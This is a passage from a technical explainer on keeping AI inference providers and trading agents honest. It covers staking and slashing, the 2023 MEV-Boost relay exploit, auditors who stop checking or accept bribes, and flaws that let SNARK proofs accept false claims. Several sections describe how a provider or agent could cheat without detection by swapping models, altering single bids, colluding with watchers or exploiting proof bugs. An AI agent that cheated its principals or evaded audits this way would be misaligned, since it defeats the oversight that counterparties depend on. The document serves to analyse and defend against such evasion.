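- Audits become more frequent when a provider's replies or response times look suspicious, or when other providers give different answers to the same request.
- The fraction taken rises from 20 per cent for a provider with a clean record to 50 per cent for one that has failed an audit.
- The stake stays exposed to penalties, in gradually falling amounts, for 200 rounds after the provider asks to withdraw it.

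In simulations with deliberately weak starting penalties, these rules cut the profit from steady cheating from 13.6 per cent of honest income under ordinary partial slashing to 6.2 per cent, and the profit from cheating and then leaving from 13.5 to 9.3 per cent. With a starting fraction of 30 per cent, neither strategy was profitable. The required stake falls from 130 to 120 fees at δ = 0.95, and from 175 to 100 fees at δ = 0.995.

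The higher fraction only delays the point at which penalties start to shrink. On a stake of 100, the first four failed audits cost 20, 40, 20 and 10. The higher fraction is also permanent, because the update rule never lowers the estimated risk of a provider that has failed an audit, however many it later passes. One false alarm therefore leaves an honest provider permanently exposed to the higher fraction.

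The suspicion score is based on differences between models. Shang and colleagues tested it on nine pairs of Qwen2.5 models, and in all nine it responded more strongly to cheating than their calculations had assumed. But the only cheating they tested was swapping one model for another. A trading agent's owner who runs M faithfully but changes one bid in a thousand would hardly affect the score. The mathematical guarantee also covers only providers that cheat at a steady rate, in at least a tenth of rounds.

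### When the gain can jump

All these conditions assume that Δ is known. The saving from using a cheaper model is fairly predictable, but the profit from breaking a trading rule is not. A stake deters all defections worth up to cαS but no others, provided the agent can tell whether a given defection is worth more than that.

How much that leaves open depends on the distribution's tail, meaning how quickly larger gains become rarer. The table compares two invented markets in which the average gain from defecting is 3. The chance of a gain above x falls exponentially in the thin-tailed market and is 1/x^1.5 in the fat-tailed one. The audit rate is 0.1, and a failed audit takes the whole stake.

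| Stake | Largest gain deterred | Thin tail: deals above it | Thin tail: share of all gains | Fat tail: deals above it | Fat tail: share of all gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.6% | 15% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 100 | practically none | practically none | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | practically none | practically none | 0.003% | 3.2% |

A stake of 1,000 is enough in the thin-tailed market, but in the fat-tailed market each tenfold increase in the stake cuts the undeterred gains only to about a third. Someone who has watched a few hundred deals could easily confuse the two, because about 3 per cent of deals exceed 10 in both.

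Auditing every large deal helps only up to a point, because an agent that is sure to be caught can still profit if it gains more than the stake it loses. It works better to limit the size of each deal or to increase the stake with the size of the deal. Both require someone to know beforehand how much a defection could be worth, which is difficult if the agent can create the opportunity itself, as one Ethereum validator did in April 2023.

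### The MEV-Boost exploit

Sun and colleagues based their claim about fat tails on this incident. Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its ledger every 12 seconds. For each block, the network picks a proposer from its validators, the participants who have staked money to help run it. Traders can make a lot of money from the order of transactions in a block. For example, a "sandwich bot" looks for a large pending purchase, buys the same token just before it, and sells just after it at the higher price. Traders call such profits maximal extractable value (MEV).

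Most proposers leave the ordering to specialist builders, who need to be sure that the proposer will not copy their block and keep the profit. A program called MEV-Boost handles this through an intermediary called a relay, which both sides trust. Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* describes the steps:

1. The builder sends a complete block to the relay, which checks that it is valid and how much it pays the proposer.
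2. The relay shows the proposer the payment and the block's header, a short summary that doesn't reveal the transactions.
3. The proposer signs the header of the best-paying block and returns it.
4. The relay publishes the block and sends the proposer its contents.

The signature is the proposer's commitment. Ethereum slashes a proposer that signs a second block for the same slot. The second block would also normally have to race the relay's block, which has a head start.

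The attacker began preparing about 18 days earlier by staking 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency) to become a validator, according to The Block's *Ethereum MEV bots lose over $25 million in sophisticated attack*. Shortly before its turn to propose a block, it lured several bots by offering to buy thinly traded tokens at almost any price. The bots spent heavily on the same tokens, expecting to sell them at a profit moments later. Their trades went into a builder's block at the Ultra Sound relay.

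Flashbots, which maintains the relay software, explains the bug in its *Post mortem* (2023). The relay checked that the proposer had signed a header correctly, but not that the header was valid. The attacker signed a header with two of its fields set to zero. The relay tried to publish the resulting block and the network rejected it, but the relay still sent the attacker the block's contents.

The attacker could now see the bots' trades, and there was no rival block to compete with. The attacker built a new block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced its own purchases with sales, so it sold tokens to the bots at the inflated prices. The bots were left with nearly worthless tokens. In one example from the later trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. Flashbots put the total loss at about $20 million, and prosecutors later put it at $25 million.

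### What the validator paid

The penalty mechanism worked, in that everyone could see the two conflicting signatures and the network slashed and expelled the validator. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, a slashed validator at the time immediately lost 1/32 of its stake, up to 1 ETH, and then up to about 0.08 ETH more during the roughly 36 days before it could withdraw the rest. A further penalty applied only when many validators were slashed around the same time. The attacker therefore lost at most about 1.08 ETH, or roughly $1,950.

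Unchained (2023) quotes Mudit Gupta, a security officer at the blockchain company Polygon, as saying he would accept a $1,800 penalty for a $25 million profit. In the deterrence condition, c was practically 1, α was 1/32 and S was about $58,000. Even the lower estimate of Δ was about 10,000 times the penalty. Taking the whole stake would still have left the penalty about 350 times too small. Paradigm warns that losing all 32 ETH may not deter a validator when the opportunity is large enough.

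Ethereum has since reduced the initial penalty. Its current specification sets it at 1/4,096 of the stake, which is 0.0078 ETH for a validator with 32 ETH, or $14 at the 2023 price. Validators may now stake up to 2,048 ETH, and Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* gives an initial penalty of 0.5 ETH for that amount. A slashed validator still has to leave, and if one with 32 ETH loses as much while waiting to exit as in 2023, that loss is now about ten times its initial penalty.

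Ethereum's developers cut the penalty to protect honest operators. Node Monster's *Ethereum’s Validator Paradigm Shift* explains that under the old rule, a single technical mistake could have cost the largest validators 64 ETH. According to eth2book, every known slashing except the MEV-Boost exploit happened because an operator ran the same validator on two machines by mistake. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports a later case in which about 40 validators, most of them connected to one company, signed conflicting votes. The smaller penalty suits these common mistakes, but it would do almost nothing to deter a rare theft.

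### The patch

Developers released a patch within hours. Relays now send the contents only after successfully publishing the block, so a proposer can no longer get them by signing an invalid header.

Other fixes hurt honest validators. To stop proposers from asking for a block too late to publish it, relays set a deadline 2 seconds into the slot. Some honest proposers then missed their turn, and the relays extended it to 3 seconds. Paradigm found that the added checks also delayed publication. The network discarded 13 blocks in the worst hour, about five times the normal number. Developers later withdrew several of the changes.

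Miller (2023) recounts in *Disclosure* that the attacker emailed the developers later that month about another method. A proposer could request a block before its turn began, copy the transactions, and get a competing block into position before the relay's block started to spread. This would also have led to slashing. Flashbots' logs showed that nobody had used the method, and relays blocked it.

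### How far the case supports the claim about fat tails

The exploit needed both a software bug and a small penalty. The bug let the attacker avoid a race against the relay's block, and a penalty above $20 million would have made exploiting it unprofitable.

The large gap between gain and penalty supports Sun and colleagues. No ordinary stake could have covered the gain, which the attacker had deliberately made large, and the attacker could choose when to defect. Security researchers at Sigma Prime described a related attack and noted that it was rational only if the profit exceeded the penalty, usually about 1 ETH. The first attack had clearly met that condition.

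Later events suggest that the bug mattered more than the low penalty. Developers stopped this form of the attack without raising the penalty. Paradigm warned that relays were still exposed to proposers who sign two blocks and try to win the race, yet a January 2026 edition of eth2book mentions only one slashing for an attack on a relay. If the low penalty alone had made such attacks profitable, there should have been more of them. But the race is hard to win, and bot owners may have become more careful, so this is weak evidence about penalties in general.

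The case shows that a fixed stake can fall short by a factor of thousands, as Sun and colleagues argued, but it doesn't show how often that happens. It also wasn't purely a failure of the optimistic approach, because builders relied on the relay to withhold the contents as well as on the threat of slashing.

Glamsterdam, a planned Ethereum upgrade, would move the exchange between builders and proposers into Ethereum's own rules, so they would not need a relay. Developers plan to activate the upgrade on a test network on 15 December 2026 and have not set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

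### The prosecution and the acquittal

A court can impose penalties far larger than a stake, so the threat of prosecution might deter agents that slashing doesn't. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, over the exploit with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. The defence called the scheme a legitimate trading strategy, and in November 2025 the jury could not agree on a verdict.

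On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, roughly a false statement that could influence the person or system receiving it. The zeros in the header were false, but the relay did not check those fields. Clarke found that they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" (quoted in Chowdhary, 2026, *Why the Falsified Fields Didn’t Matter*). The missing check that made the exploit possible therefore also helped defeat the fraud charge.

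Prosecutors had also argued that anyone who acts as a validator implicitly promises to behave like an honest one. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group, argued in a brief it offered in support of the brothers that validators accept no terms of use and that Ethereum guides them only through profits and penalties. Clarke likewise described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She ruled only that the evidence could not support these charges, not that such schemes are legal in general.

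A court may therefore not make up the difference for someone who relies on an agent's stake. An express promise may change that. The DeFi Education Fund contrasts Ethereum with regulated exchanges, where traders agree to binding rules and courts have treated some deceptive orders as fraud. The trading agent's owner could likewise sign a contract promising that M will choose every bid. The other side could then sue over a broken promise, though this would help only if it could find the owner and the owner had money.

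### Agents with little to lose

An agent cannot pay a penalty larger than what it owns. If an agent can gain 2,000 by defecting and owns 100, a fine of 3,000 deters it no more than a fine of 100. The owner can deliberately limit what the agent can lose by running it through a company that holds only the stake.

Restaking can create the same problem without anyone planning it, because one stake may back several promises. Suppose a stake of 100 backs four services, and an agent could gain 40 by cheating any one of them. The stake is more than enough to deter the agent from cheating a single service. But if the agent cheats all four at once, it gains 160 and loses only 100, even if detection is certain.

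Sometimes other people put up part of the stake. If they supply nine-tenths of it, the operator bears only a tenth of any penalty, so the total stake must be ten times as large to deter the operator equally.

An agent that can return under a new name also has no reason to fear expulsion. The validator in the MEV-Boost exploit was less than three weeks old and had no reputation to protect. Its owner had funded it through a service that hides the source of funds. When the validator was expelled, the owner lost only future ordinary validator rewards, which the owner had probably never wanted.

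Full slashing still works against such agents, but by a smaller margin. The cheat in the earlier example ended up with 16.8r instead of 20r because it lost its later business. If it can lock up a new stake and start again at once, it keeps that business, and cheating earns less than honesty only if the stake S exceeds Δ/c.

New names do more damage to rules that depend on a provider's record, because a newcomer starts without one. With the parameters Shang and colleagues suggest, a newcomer faces an audit rate of 1 per cent and a penalty of 21.5 per cent of its stake. At the 100-fee stake calculated for δ = 0.995, its average penalty for cheating is about 0.21 fees. The gain is 0.25 fees, so cheating is profitable until suspicion builds up. On these figures, deterring a newcomer from the start would take a stake of at least 116 fees, and that minimum would rise to 125 fees as clean audits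 reduced the penalty to 20 per cent of the stake. Shang and colleagues also derive a condition meant to make new identities unprofitable, but the inequality they state is the reverse of the one in their proof.

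## Who does the watching

The stakes in the previous section deter cheating only if an auditor checks results at a known rate. But audits take work, and an auditor who never finds anything has little reason to continue. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma in a paper about cryptocurrency miners, who can earn more by accepting blocks without validating them.

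Any optimistic method has the same problem. If the penalties work, nobody cheats. A watcher who reruns the model then pays for the computation and finds nothing, so a watcher who cares only about money stops, and once nobody is checking, cheating becomes profitable again.

Most of the work on this problem concerns optimistic rollups. These networks process transactions separately from Ethereum and post the results to it, with a challenge window of about a week. The two largest are Base and Arbitrum.

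### The inspection game

Suppose a provider decides whether to cheat while a watcher decides whether to check. A check costs the watcher k, and catching a cheat earns the watcher a reward R. The provider gains Δ by cheating but loses its stake S if caught. The table lists the provider's payoff first and the watcher's second, both relative to the case where the provider is honest and the watcher doesn't check.

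| | Watcher checks | Watcher doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider is honest** | 0, −k | 0, 0 |
| **Provider cheats** | Δ − S, R − k | Δ, 0 |

If S is greater than Δ and R is greater than k, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because the watcher does better by checking only if the provider cheats, and the provider does better by cheating only if the watcher doesn't check. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random.

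The watcher and the provider will each choose at random only if both of their options earn the same. If the provider cheats with probability q, checking earns the watcher qR − k on average and not checking earns 0, so q = k/R. If the watcher checks with probability p, cheating earns the provider Δ − pS on average, so p = Δ/S.

With k = 0.1, R = 10, Δ = 2 and S = 25, the provider cheats on 1 per cent of results and the watcher checks 8 per cent. If the stake doubles to 50, the provider still cheats on 1 per cent, but the watcher checks only 4 per cent. The share of results that are false and unchecked therefore rises from 0.92 to 0.96 per cent. The provider's cheating rate here depends only on the watcher's cost and reward, not on the stake.

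A higher reward or a cheaper check reduces cheating. For example, if the watcher receives the whole stake as a reward, doubling the stake halves the rate of cheating. But no finite reward eliminates cheating, as *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) also points out. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) similarly concludes that the intended behaviour isn't an equilibrium even with one provider and one watcher.

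Recruiting more watchers helps less than one might expect. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten verifiers is as likely to be malicious as honest, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one is honest. But an honest verifier protects users only if it checks. With ten self-interested watchers in the game above, the chance that at least one checks a given result is still 8 per cent, because at that rate the provider does equally well by cheating or being honest. Each watcher therefore checks less than 1 per cent of results. Cheating becomes slightly more common, since watchers who catch the same cheat must share the reward.

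### Planted errors

Truebit, which Teutsch helped design, is a protocol for outsourcing computation that gives watchers wrong answers to find even when every provider is honest. On a few randomly chosen tasks, it makes the provider submit a wrong answer, and a watcher who reports it wins a jackpot. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) explains that the extra payoff from checking then doesn't depend on how often anyone really cheats.

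If one task in 1,000 contains a planted error and a check costs 0.1, the jackpot has to be above 100 for checking to be worthwhile. The funder then pays at least 0.1 per task on average, the same as the cost of one check. The jackpot avoids paying watchers who never check, but it doesn't make checking cheaper.

The main weakness is that the provider knows which answers are planted, so it can tip off a friend or claim the jackpot through a second account. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they all come from a swapped model, watchers can rely on a quick test for swapped models and miss a single altered bid.

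The trading agent can't place deliberately wrong bids with real money, so its owner would have to plant errors in practice requests that never reach the exchange. A watcher who could recognise those requests from the exchange's records would check only them.

### Making watchers prove that they checked

Conway and colleagues use an "attention challenge". Before revealing its result, the provider publishes a hash of the result combined with its own address. Each registered watcher runs the model and hashes the result with the watcher's own address. If this hash falls below a threshold, the watcher must respond or pay a penalty. Watchers who haven't run the model can't tell whether they have to respond. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of a check.

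In their example, a reply from GPT-3.5 costs $0.001 to compute. A watcher has to respond once in 1,000 requests, at $1 in blockchain fees per response, and locks up $1 to cover the penalty. Fees and interest together come to $0.002 per request for each watcher, twice the cost of the computation. At these values the expected penalty only equals the cost of a check, so the real cost per request has to be slightly higher. The scheme also penalizes watchers for skipping checks but doesn't pay them for checking. If nobody cheats, a watcher who always checks loses money on every request, so someone has to pay watchers to register.

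Arbitrum's documentation cites *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) for the finding that paying parties to check can produce an equilibrium in which they always do. But one operator can register many watchers and run the computation once for all of them, so the payments may not buy separate checks. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem for Arbitrum in *One Node, Two Roles*. They show that if the total reward doesn't fall as more identities join, one identity per operator is stable only while the number of operators is at most one plus twice the ratio of the cost of an extra identity to the cost of running a node.

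Running an Arbitrum node costs about $1 an hour. In TRACE, each identity has to produce its own proof that it holds a record of the run, and an extra identity costs $0.91 an hour. The limit on how many independent operators the reward can sustain is 1 + 2 × 0.91 = 2.82, so it can sustain only two. Making the record 16 times longer raises the limit to 29, but by the same formula each identity then has to spend at least $14 an hour on proofs to get its operator to do $1 worth of checking.

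Alternatively, the reward can shrink once the number of identities passes a target. Anchuri and colleagues found that 30 operators with one identity each can be stable under this rule, but in one of their examples 15 operators with two identities each would be stable too.

*Proof of Diligence* (2024) describes a less demanding scheme in which each watcher proves that it knows a short summary of the run. A watcher can pass this check by copying the summary from someone else. The scheme discourages deals to share summaries by letting other watchers challenge incorrect proofs and by rewarding whistleblowers. Anchuri and colleagues point out that these measures don't stop an operator from reusing one summary for all its identities.

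### Comparing watchers' reports

Peer prediction pays watchers based on how their reports compare, and *It Takes Two* (2024) applies it to the verifier's dilemma. Paying two watchers whenever they agree would fail, because both could report "correct" every time. One simple alternative pays them for agreeing on a task but subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is measured by comparing their reports on different tasks.

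Suppose 10 per cent of results are false. Two diligent watchers agree on every shared task, and their reports on different tasks match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so their score is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. Two watchers who always report "correct" score 1 − 1 = 0. But if only 1 per cent of results are false, the diligent pair's score falls to about 0.02, and with no false results it is 0. This rule therefore still needs planted errors or some remaining cheating to reward diligence.

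It also can't detect watchers who coordinate. If both report "false" for every task whose number ends in zero, they score 0.18 without checking anything. According to *It Takes Two*, one existing scoring rule has another loophole that lets a watcher who reverses every report still earn the maximum.

### Rivals and counterparties

Someone who would lose money from a false result has a reason to check even without a special reward. Conway and colleagues include this loss, L, in their version of the inspection game, where the provider cheats with probability k/(R + L). If the watcher in the earlier example would lose 90 from undetected cheating, the cheating rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

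This works best when one party bears most of the loss. If 1,000 users share a loss of 90, each loses 0.09, less than the 0.1 that a check costs. Without a reward, none of them would check even if they were certain that the provider had cheated.

The trading agent's counterparties and rivals are obvious candidates to monitor it, but they don't always benefit when it keeps its promise. A seller has no reason to report an agent that bid too high. A rival may want to check every bid, but the owner may not want to give a competitor M's weights.

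### When the watcher works for the provider

A watcher who would earn 10 for catching a cheat might accept a bribe of 11 to stay silent. The bribe isn't worth paying if the provider gains only 2 by cheating, but a provider that stands to gain 2,000 could pay ten watchers 11 each and keep 1,890. Choosing watchers at random after the provider has committed to its result makes it harder for the provider to arrange bribes in advance.

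The problem remains open for AI inference services. Shang and colleagues assume an honest verifier in their main model. To handle collusion, they rely on a group of challengers that includes at least one honest member. They list collusion and challengers' incentives as open problems.

A provider can also be its own watcher. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider, once an honest party has challenged its false result, can open a second dispute from another account it controls and let that account win first. If the winner receives 90 per cent of a stake of 100, the provider loses only 10.

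The provider doesn't need a second account if it can sell the reward. In Lee's model, it auctions the right to win the dispute first, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the reward is 100 and nine watchers value it at between 98 and 100. The provider recovers 99.6 on average, and the winner gains about 0.2 before the costs of taking part. More competition between watchers therefore lets a cheating provider recover more of the reward.

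Paying watchers a smaller share of a provider's stake limits how much the provider can recover, but it also gives watchers less reason to check. If watchers receive half the stake, the provider can recover at most half, so the stake has to be twice as large. Lee proposes holding rewards in escrow and having challengers commit to their challenges before revealing them.

### Delay and exhaustion

An honest watcher who finds a false result still has to win the dispute. In the bisection game, the watcher is certain to win if they can keep making moves, so attackers may try to make disputes too long or too expensive to continue.

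In Arbitrum's original protocol, each party could take part in only one dispute at a time. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, explain how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker registers N identities and stakes one on a false result and the others on the correct one. These others challenge the false result one after another and deliberately lose, as slowly as possible. An honest party may have to wait about 2N challenge periods, or 20 weeks with ten identities and a period of one week. Arbitrum therefore allowed only a list of known parties to take part.

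Attackers can also post more false claims than honest challengers have the resources to handle, a threat that *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes.

In BoLD, which Offchain Labs designed to replace the original protocol, parties commit to the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one. There is only one correct sequence, so each question in the bisection game has only one correct answer. Any honest party can take over a defence that another has started, and a single stake on the correct result is enough for all of them.

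The disputes run at the same time. Each claim has a timer that runs while no competing claim opposes it, and the protocol combines these timers to decide which result wins. The process ends within two challenge periods, however many false claims the attacker makes. For Arbitrum, the limit is 14 days, with seven to raise a dispute and seven to settle it.

Alvarez and colleagues estimate that eight false claims could delay the tournament method mentioned earlier by at least five weeks in the worst case. But the tournament's fees for honest parties grow only with the logarithm of the number of false claims, while in BoLD they can grow in proportion to that number.

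BoLD limits the cost through deposits. Posting a result on Arbitrum requires 3,600 ETH, and the two more detailed levels of a dispute require 555 and 79 ETH. Honest parties can pool their money and get their deposits back, while attackers lose theirs. Arbitrum calculates that, when Ethereum's fees are very high, attackers must spend $6.46 for every $1 that defenders spend. Raising this ratio to 1,000 would require an opening deposit of a million ETH, or about $2.6 billion, which hardly any honest party could afford. At the current ratio, an attacker with $65 million could force defenders to raise $10 million at short notice.

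An attacker could also pay to keep the defenders' moves out of Ethereum's blocks. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) gives figures for this attack. A defender needs to make at most about 60 moves in a week, during which Ethereum produces some 50,000 blocks. About 1,000 of these come from proposers who use standard software to choose transactions. At the block size of early 2025, the attacker had to outbid the defender for 59 times as much space to crowd a move out of one of those 1,000 blocks, and would have to do this in more than 900 of them.

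### What rollups show

Arbitrum's original protocol dates from 2020, and BoLD replaced it on 12 February 2025. Delphi Digital's *A Look at Dispute Resolution Protocols in Optimistic Rollups*, written before open participation became common, describes the systems then in use as relying on approved parties with reputations to protect. Experience with those systems is weak evidence about whether unpaid strangers would keep checking. A lack of disputes would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean there was no cheating or that nobody was checking for it.

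Base and Arbitrum now let anyone dispute a result, but Anchuri and colleagues note that validators usually earn nothing for checking results that turn out to be correct. On Arbitrum, defenders who put up a deposit during a dispute can share 1 per cent of what the attacker forfeits. Arbitrum keeps this bounty small so that honest parties don't waste resources racing each other to make every move. It acknowledges in its documentation that BoLD, its dispute protocol, doesn't fully solve the verifier's dilemma.

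The inspection game gives a rough estimate of how often a provider would cheat under this bounty. Anchuri and colleagues value the main deposit at $9.8 million, so the 1 per cent bounty is $98,000. Arbitrum posts a result about once an hour, and checking it costs about $1. If the bounty were the only reason to check, the provider would cheat on one result in 98,000, or about once every 11 years.

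The deposit is a weak deterrent against a very large theft. A successful dispute cancels the false result, so a caught cheat loses both the gain, Δ, and the deposit, S. The required checking rate is then Δ/(Δ + S) instead of Δ/S. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* puts the assets at stake on Arbitrum at about $10 billion. If a false result could steal all of that, watchers would have to catch more than 99.9 per cent of such attempts to make them unprofitable.

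Arbitrum therefore depends mostly on people who would lose money if nobody checked. Its documentation describes the honest side as everyone with funds in the system, and some of them have enough at stake to pay $1 an hour for a node. A trading agent's small bids may matter to only one counterparty, so the agent's owner can't count on similar protection.

### Proofs without watchers

With a SNARK, the check happens before anyone accepts the result, so the system doesn't depend on an honest watcher and there is nobody to bribe. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) adds that proof-based rollups are immune to attackers who post more claims than challengers can verify.

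Someone still has to refuse results that arrive without a valid proof. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) warns that even when a proof takes little effort to check, it takes less to assume that somebody else has checked it. But with a SNARK, anyone who relies on a result can easily check it themselves, whether or not anyone else does.

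## How cryptographic guarantees fail

In theory, a SNARK almost never accepts a false claim. Solberg puts Sable's soundness error at 2^−103, or about one in 10^31. The main risk is that one of the assumptions behind this figure is wrong. The figure assumes that the equations describe the promised computation, that the programmers implemented every check, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think.

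### Missing equations

If a programmer forgets to limit the remainder in the equations for a rounding step, a trading agent's owner could round to any number and manipulate a bid. Ordinary tests don't reveal the mistake, because an honest prover rounds correctly with or without the limits.

Programmers call the list of equations a circuit, and call it under-constrained if it lacks an equation it needs. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collects 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK software from audits, public disclosures and bug trackers.

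| Where the flaw was | Vulnerabilities | Could let a false claim pass |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 94 |
| Prover or verifier code | 23 | 17 |
| Application around the proof | 13 | 11 |
| Compiler | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 141 | 124 |

Chaliasos and colleagues found that 95 of the 99 circuit flaws involved missing constraints, accounting for two-thirds of all the vulnerabilities they studied. The most common cause was a mistake in translating a program's logic into equations. Of the 107 audit reports they read, 75 described at least one flaw specific to SNARKs. That figure measures how often auditors catch such flaws, not how many remain in deployed systems. In early 2024, the researchers knew of no public attack that had used one.

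### Four years in Zcash

The most serious recent case is in Orchard, a part of the cryptocurrency Zcash that hides who pays whom and how much. To spend a coin there, the owner publishes a serial number calculated from the coin and a secret key, and the network rejects any number already published. The owner also proves that the key is the right one. Roughly, the proof checks that the key multiplied by a value belonging to the coin matches the coin's address.

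According to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the circuit copied that value into the multiplication without an equation requiring the copy to match the original. In ordinary numbers, suppose the value is 6 and the address is 42, so the right key is 7. A cheater could use 3 as the key and 14 as the copy, which also gives 42. A wrong key produces a new serial number, so the cheater could spend the same coin repeatedly.

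The flaw dated from May 2022. Several audits had missed it, according to BlockSec (2026). The researcher Taylor Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8 (Schneier on Security, *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, 2026). Zcash's developers blocked Orchard transactions on 1 June and had a corrected circuit running two days later.

There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, but double-spending would have left none, because the proofs hide the values a cheater would have changed. Security Affairs reports that Zcash's price fell 43 per cent on the news.

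### Values left out of the hash

In a Fiat–Shamir proof, the prover hashes everything so far to get the verifier's next random number. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes six proof systems that left something out of the hash: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. These systems prove general programs, but they use the same tools as provers for neural networks, including sum-check, GKR and lookups.

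The earlier sum-check example shows how a cheat can exploit the omission. The true sum was 100, the prover's polynomial was 40 + 18Y + 2Y², and at Y = 4 the commitments gave 144. To save space, many systems send only the first and last coefficients, and the verifier works out the middle one from the claimed sum. If the claimed sum isn't in the hash, a cheat can send 44 and 2, learn that Y is 4, and only then choose the sum. Claiming 107 makes the middle coefficient 17. The polynomial then gives 44 + 17 × 4 + 2 × 16 = 144, which matches the commitments, so the verifier accepts a false sum.

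In real systems, a cheater can usually adjust several such values and solve for all of them together. OtterSec's researchers could "prove" that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Each repair took one or two lines of code, and all six teams had made theirs by March 2026.

OtterSec gives several reasons why this mistake recurs. Academic papers usually describe the version with a live verifier and leave the hashing to programmers. Each module's programmers may assume that another module includes a value in the hash. Hashing takes time, so developers are tempted to skip values that seem harmless. Cantina's list of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 includes a similar failure in the Solana blockchain's confidential transfers.

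### A program that predicts the question

Even a correct implementation of Fiat–Shamir lacks a complete security proof. Cryptographers usually analyse it as if the hash were a truly random function, but a real hash is a program that other programs can run. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov used this in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) to attack GKR-type proofs.

Researchers built a computation that contains the proof system's hash function, so it can work out the verifier's random number r as it runs and fit its output to r. Suppose it outputs v₀ = r and v₁ = r − 1, which are never both 0, and a cheating prover claims that both are. The verifier checks the claim against the polynomial (1 − x)v₀ + xv₁ only at x = r. If r is 4, the outputs are 4 and 3, and the polynomial equals −3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 0 at that point, as the false claim requires.

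The three researchers also showed that for any program, a cheat can write a second program that always gives the same outputs, yet has a valid-looking proof of a false output. Testing a program's outputs is therefore not enough to rule out the attack.

The attack needs a program that can compute the hash, so designers can respond by choosing a hash that takes more steps than the proof system allows. Arnon and Yogev (2025) proposed a version of Fiat–Shamir that adds a computational puzzle to block such attacks. The trading agent's counterparties can also insist on a standard network design, so that the owner chooses only the weights. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the situations in which the attack works "highly contrived" and expects no practical attacks to follow (*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier on Security). The six omissions that OtterSec found are the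 more pressing danger.

### Secrets from the setup

Some proof systems need a setup in which someone generates a secret number, publishes values derived from it, and then destroys the number. Anyone who keeps a copy of the number can forge proofs.

KZG, a widely used polynomial commitment, fails if the prover knows the secret number s used to set it up. To commit to a polynomial f, the prover publishes a disguised form of f(s). If s is 3, then x + 1 and 2x − 2 both give 4, so they have the same commitment. Finding such a pair is infeasible without knowing s, but a prover who knows it can commit to one polynomial and later answer questions with the other. To avoid trusting one person, projects usually have many people contribute to the secret, which stays safe if at least one of them destroys their share.

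The first recorded thefts through a flaw in deployed proof cryptography, according to Rekt News' *DEFAULT SETTINGS* (2026), came from a setup that nobody had finished. The victims, Veil Cash and FoomCash, were services for private payments that used Groth16, a system with very short proofs. Leaving out the disguise, its verifier checks that

A × B = α × β + L × γ + C × δ.

The prover supplies A, B and C, the verifier calculates L from the public claim, and the Greek letters come from the setup. Normally γ and δ are unrelated, so the prover can't use C to cancel L. The developers of both services had skipped a setup command, which left γ and δ at the same default value. A dishonest prover could then set A to α, B to β and C to −L, and the check would pass for any claim.

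Veil Cash lost 2.9 ETH, and FoomCash lost $2.26 million a few days later, though not all of that was theft. Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof* reports that one person took about $320,000 under a public FoomCash challenge whose only rule was the code, and that the security company Decurity drained the Ethereum side in what it called a rescue.

### Elliptic curves and hashes

Proof systems also differ in the mathematics they rely on.

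| Proof system | Relies on | Secret from setup | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Elliptic curves | One per circuit | Forged proofs |
| Plonk with KZG | Elliptic curves | One for all circuits | Forged proofs |
| Halo2 with Bulletproofs commitments | Elliptic curves | None | Forged proofs |
| Plonky2, Sable | Hash functions | None | No known break |

The curve-based systems assume that nobody can work out which power of g equals h, as in the hidden-price example. zkLLM makes the same assumption. A large quantum computer could find that power, and in the systems with a setup it could recover the secret from the published values. It would also weaken hash functions somewhat, but designers can compensate with longer hashes.

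A quantum computer that could break deployed elliptic-curve keys still seems some way off. In April 2026, Project Eleven (2026), a company working on quantum threats, gave a prize for the largest public quantum attack on an elliptic-curve key so far. The key had 15 bits, few enough for an ordinary computer to try all 32,768 possibilities in an instant. Deployed keys usually have about 256 bits.

A forgery made years later can't undo a bid that an exchange has already accepted. But an elliptic-curve fingerprint of M's weights might have to stay secure for years, and an owner with a quantum computer could make different weights match it.

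Some projects wrap a hash-based proof in a Groth16 proof to make it shorter. Chaliasos and colleagues point out that the result is only as trustworthy as its weakest part, so the wrapping brings back the setup secret. It also brings back the quantum risk.

### What happened to proximity gaps

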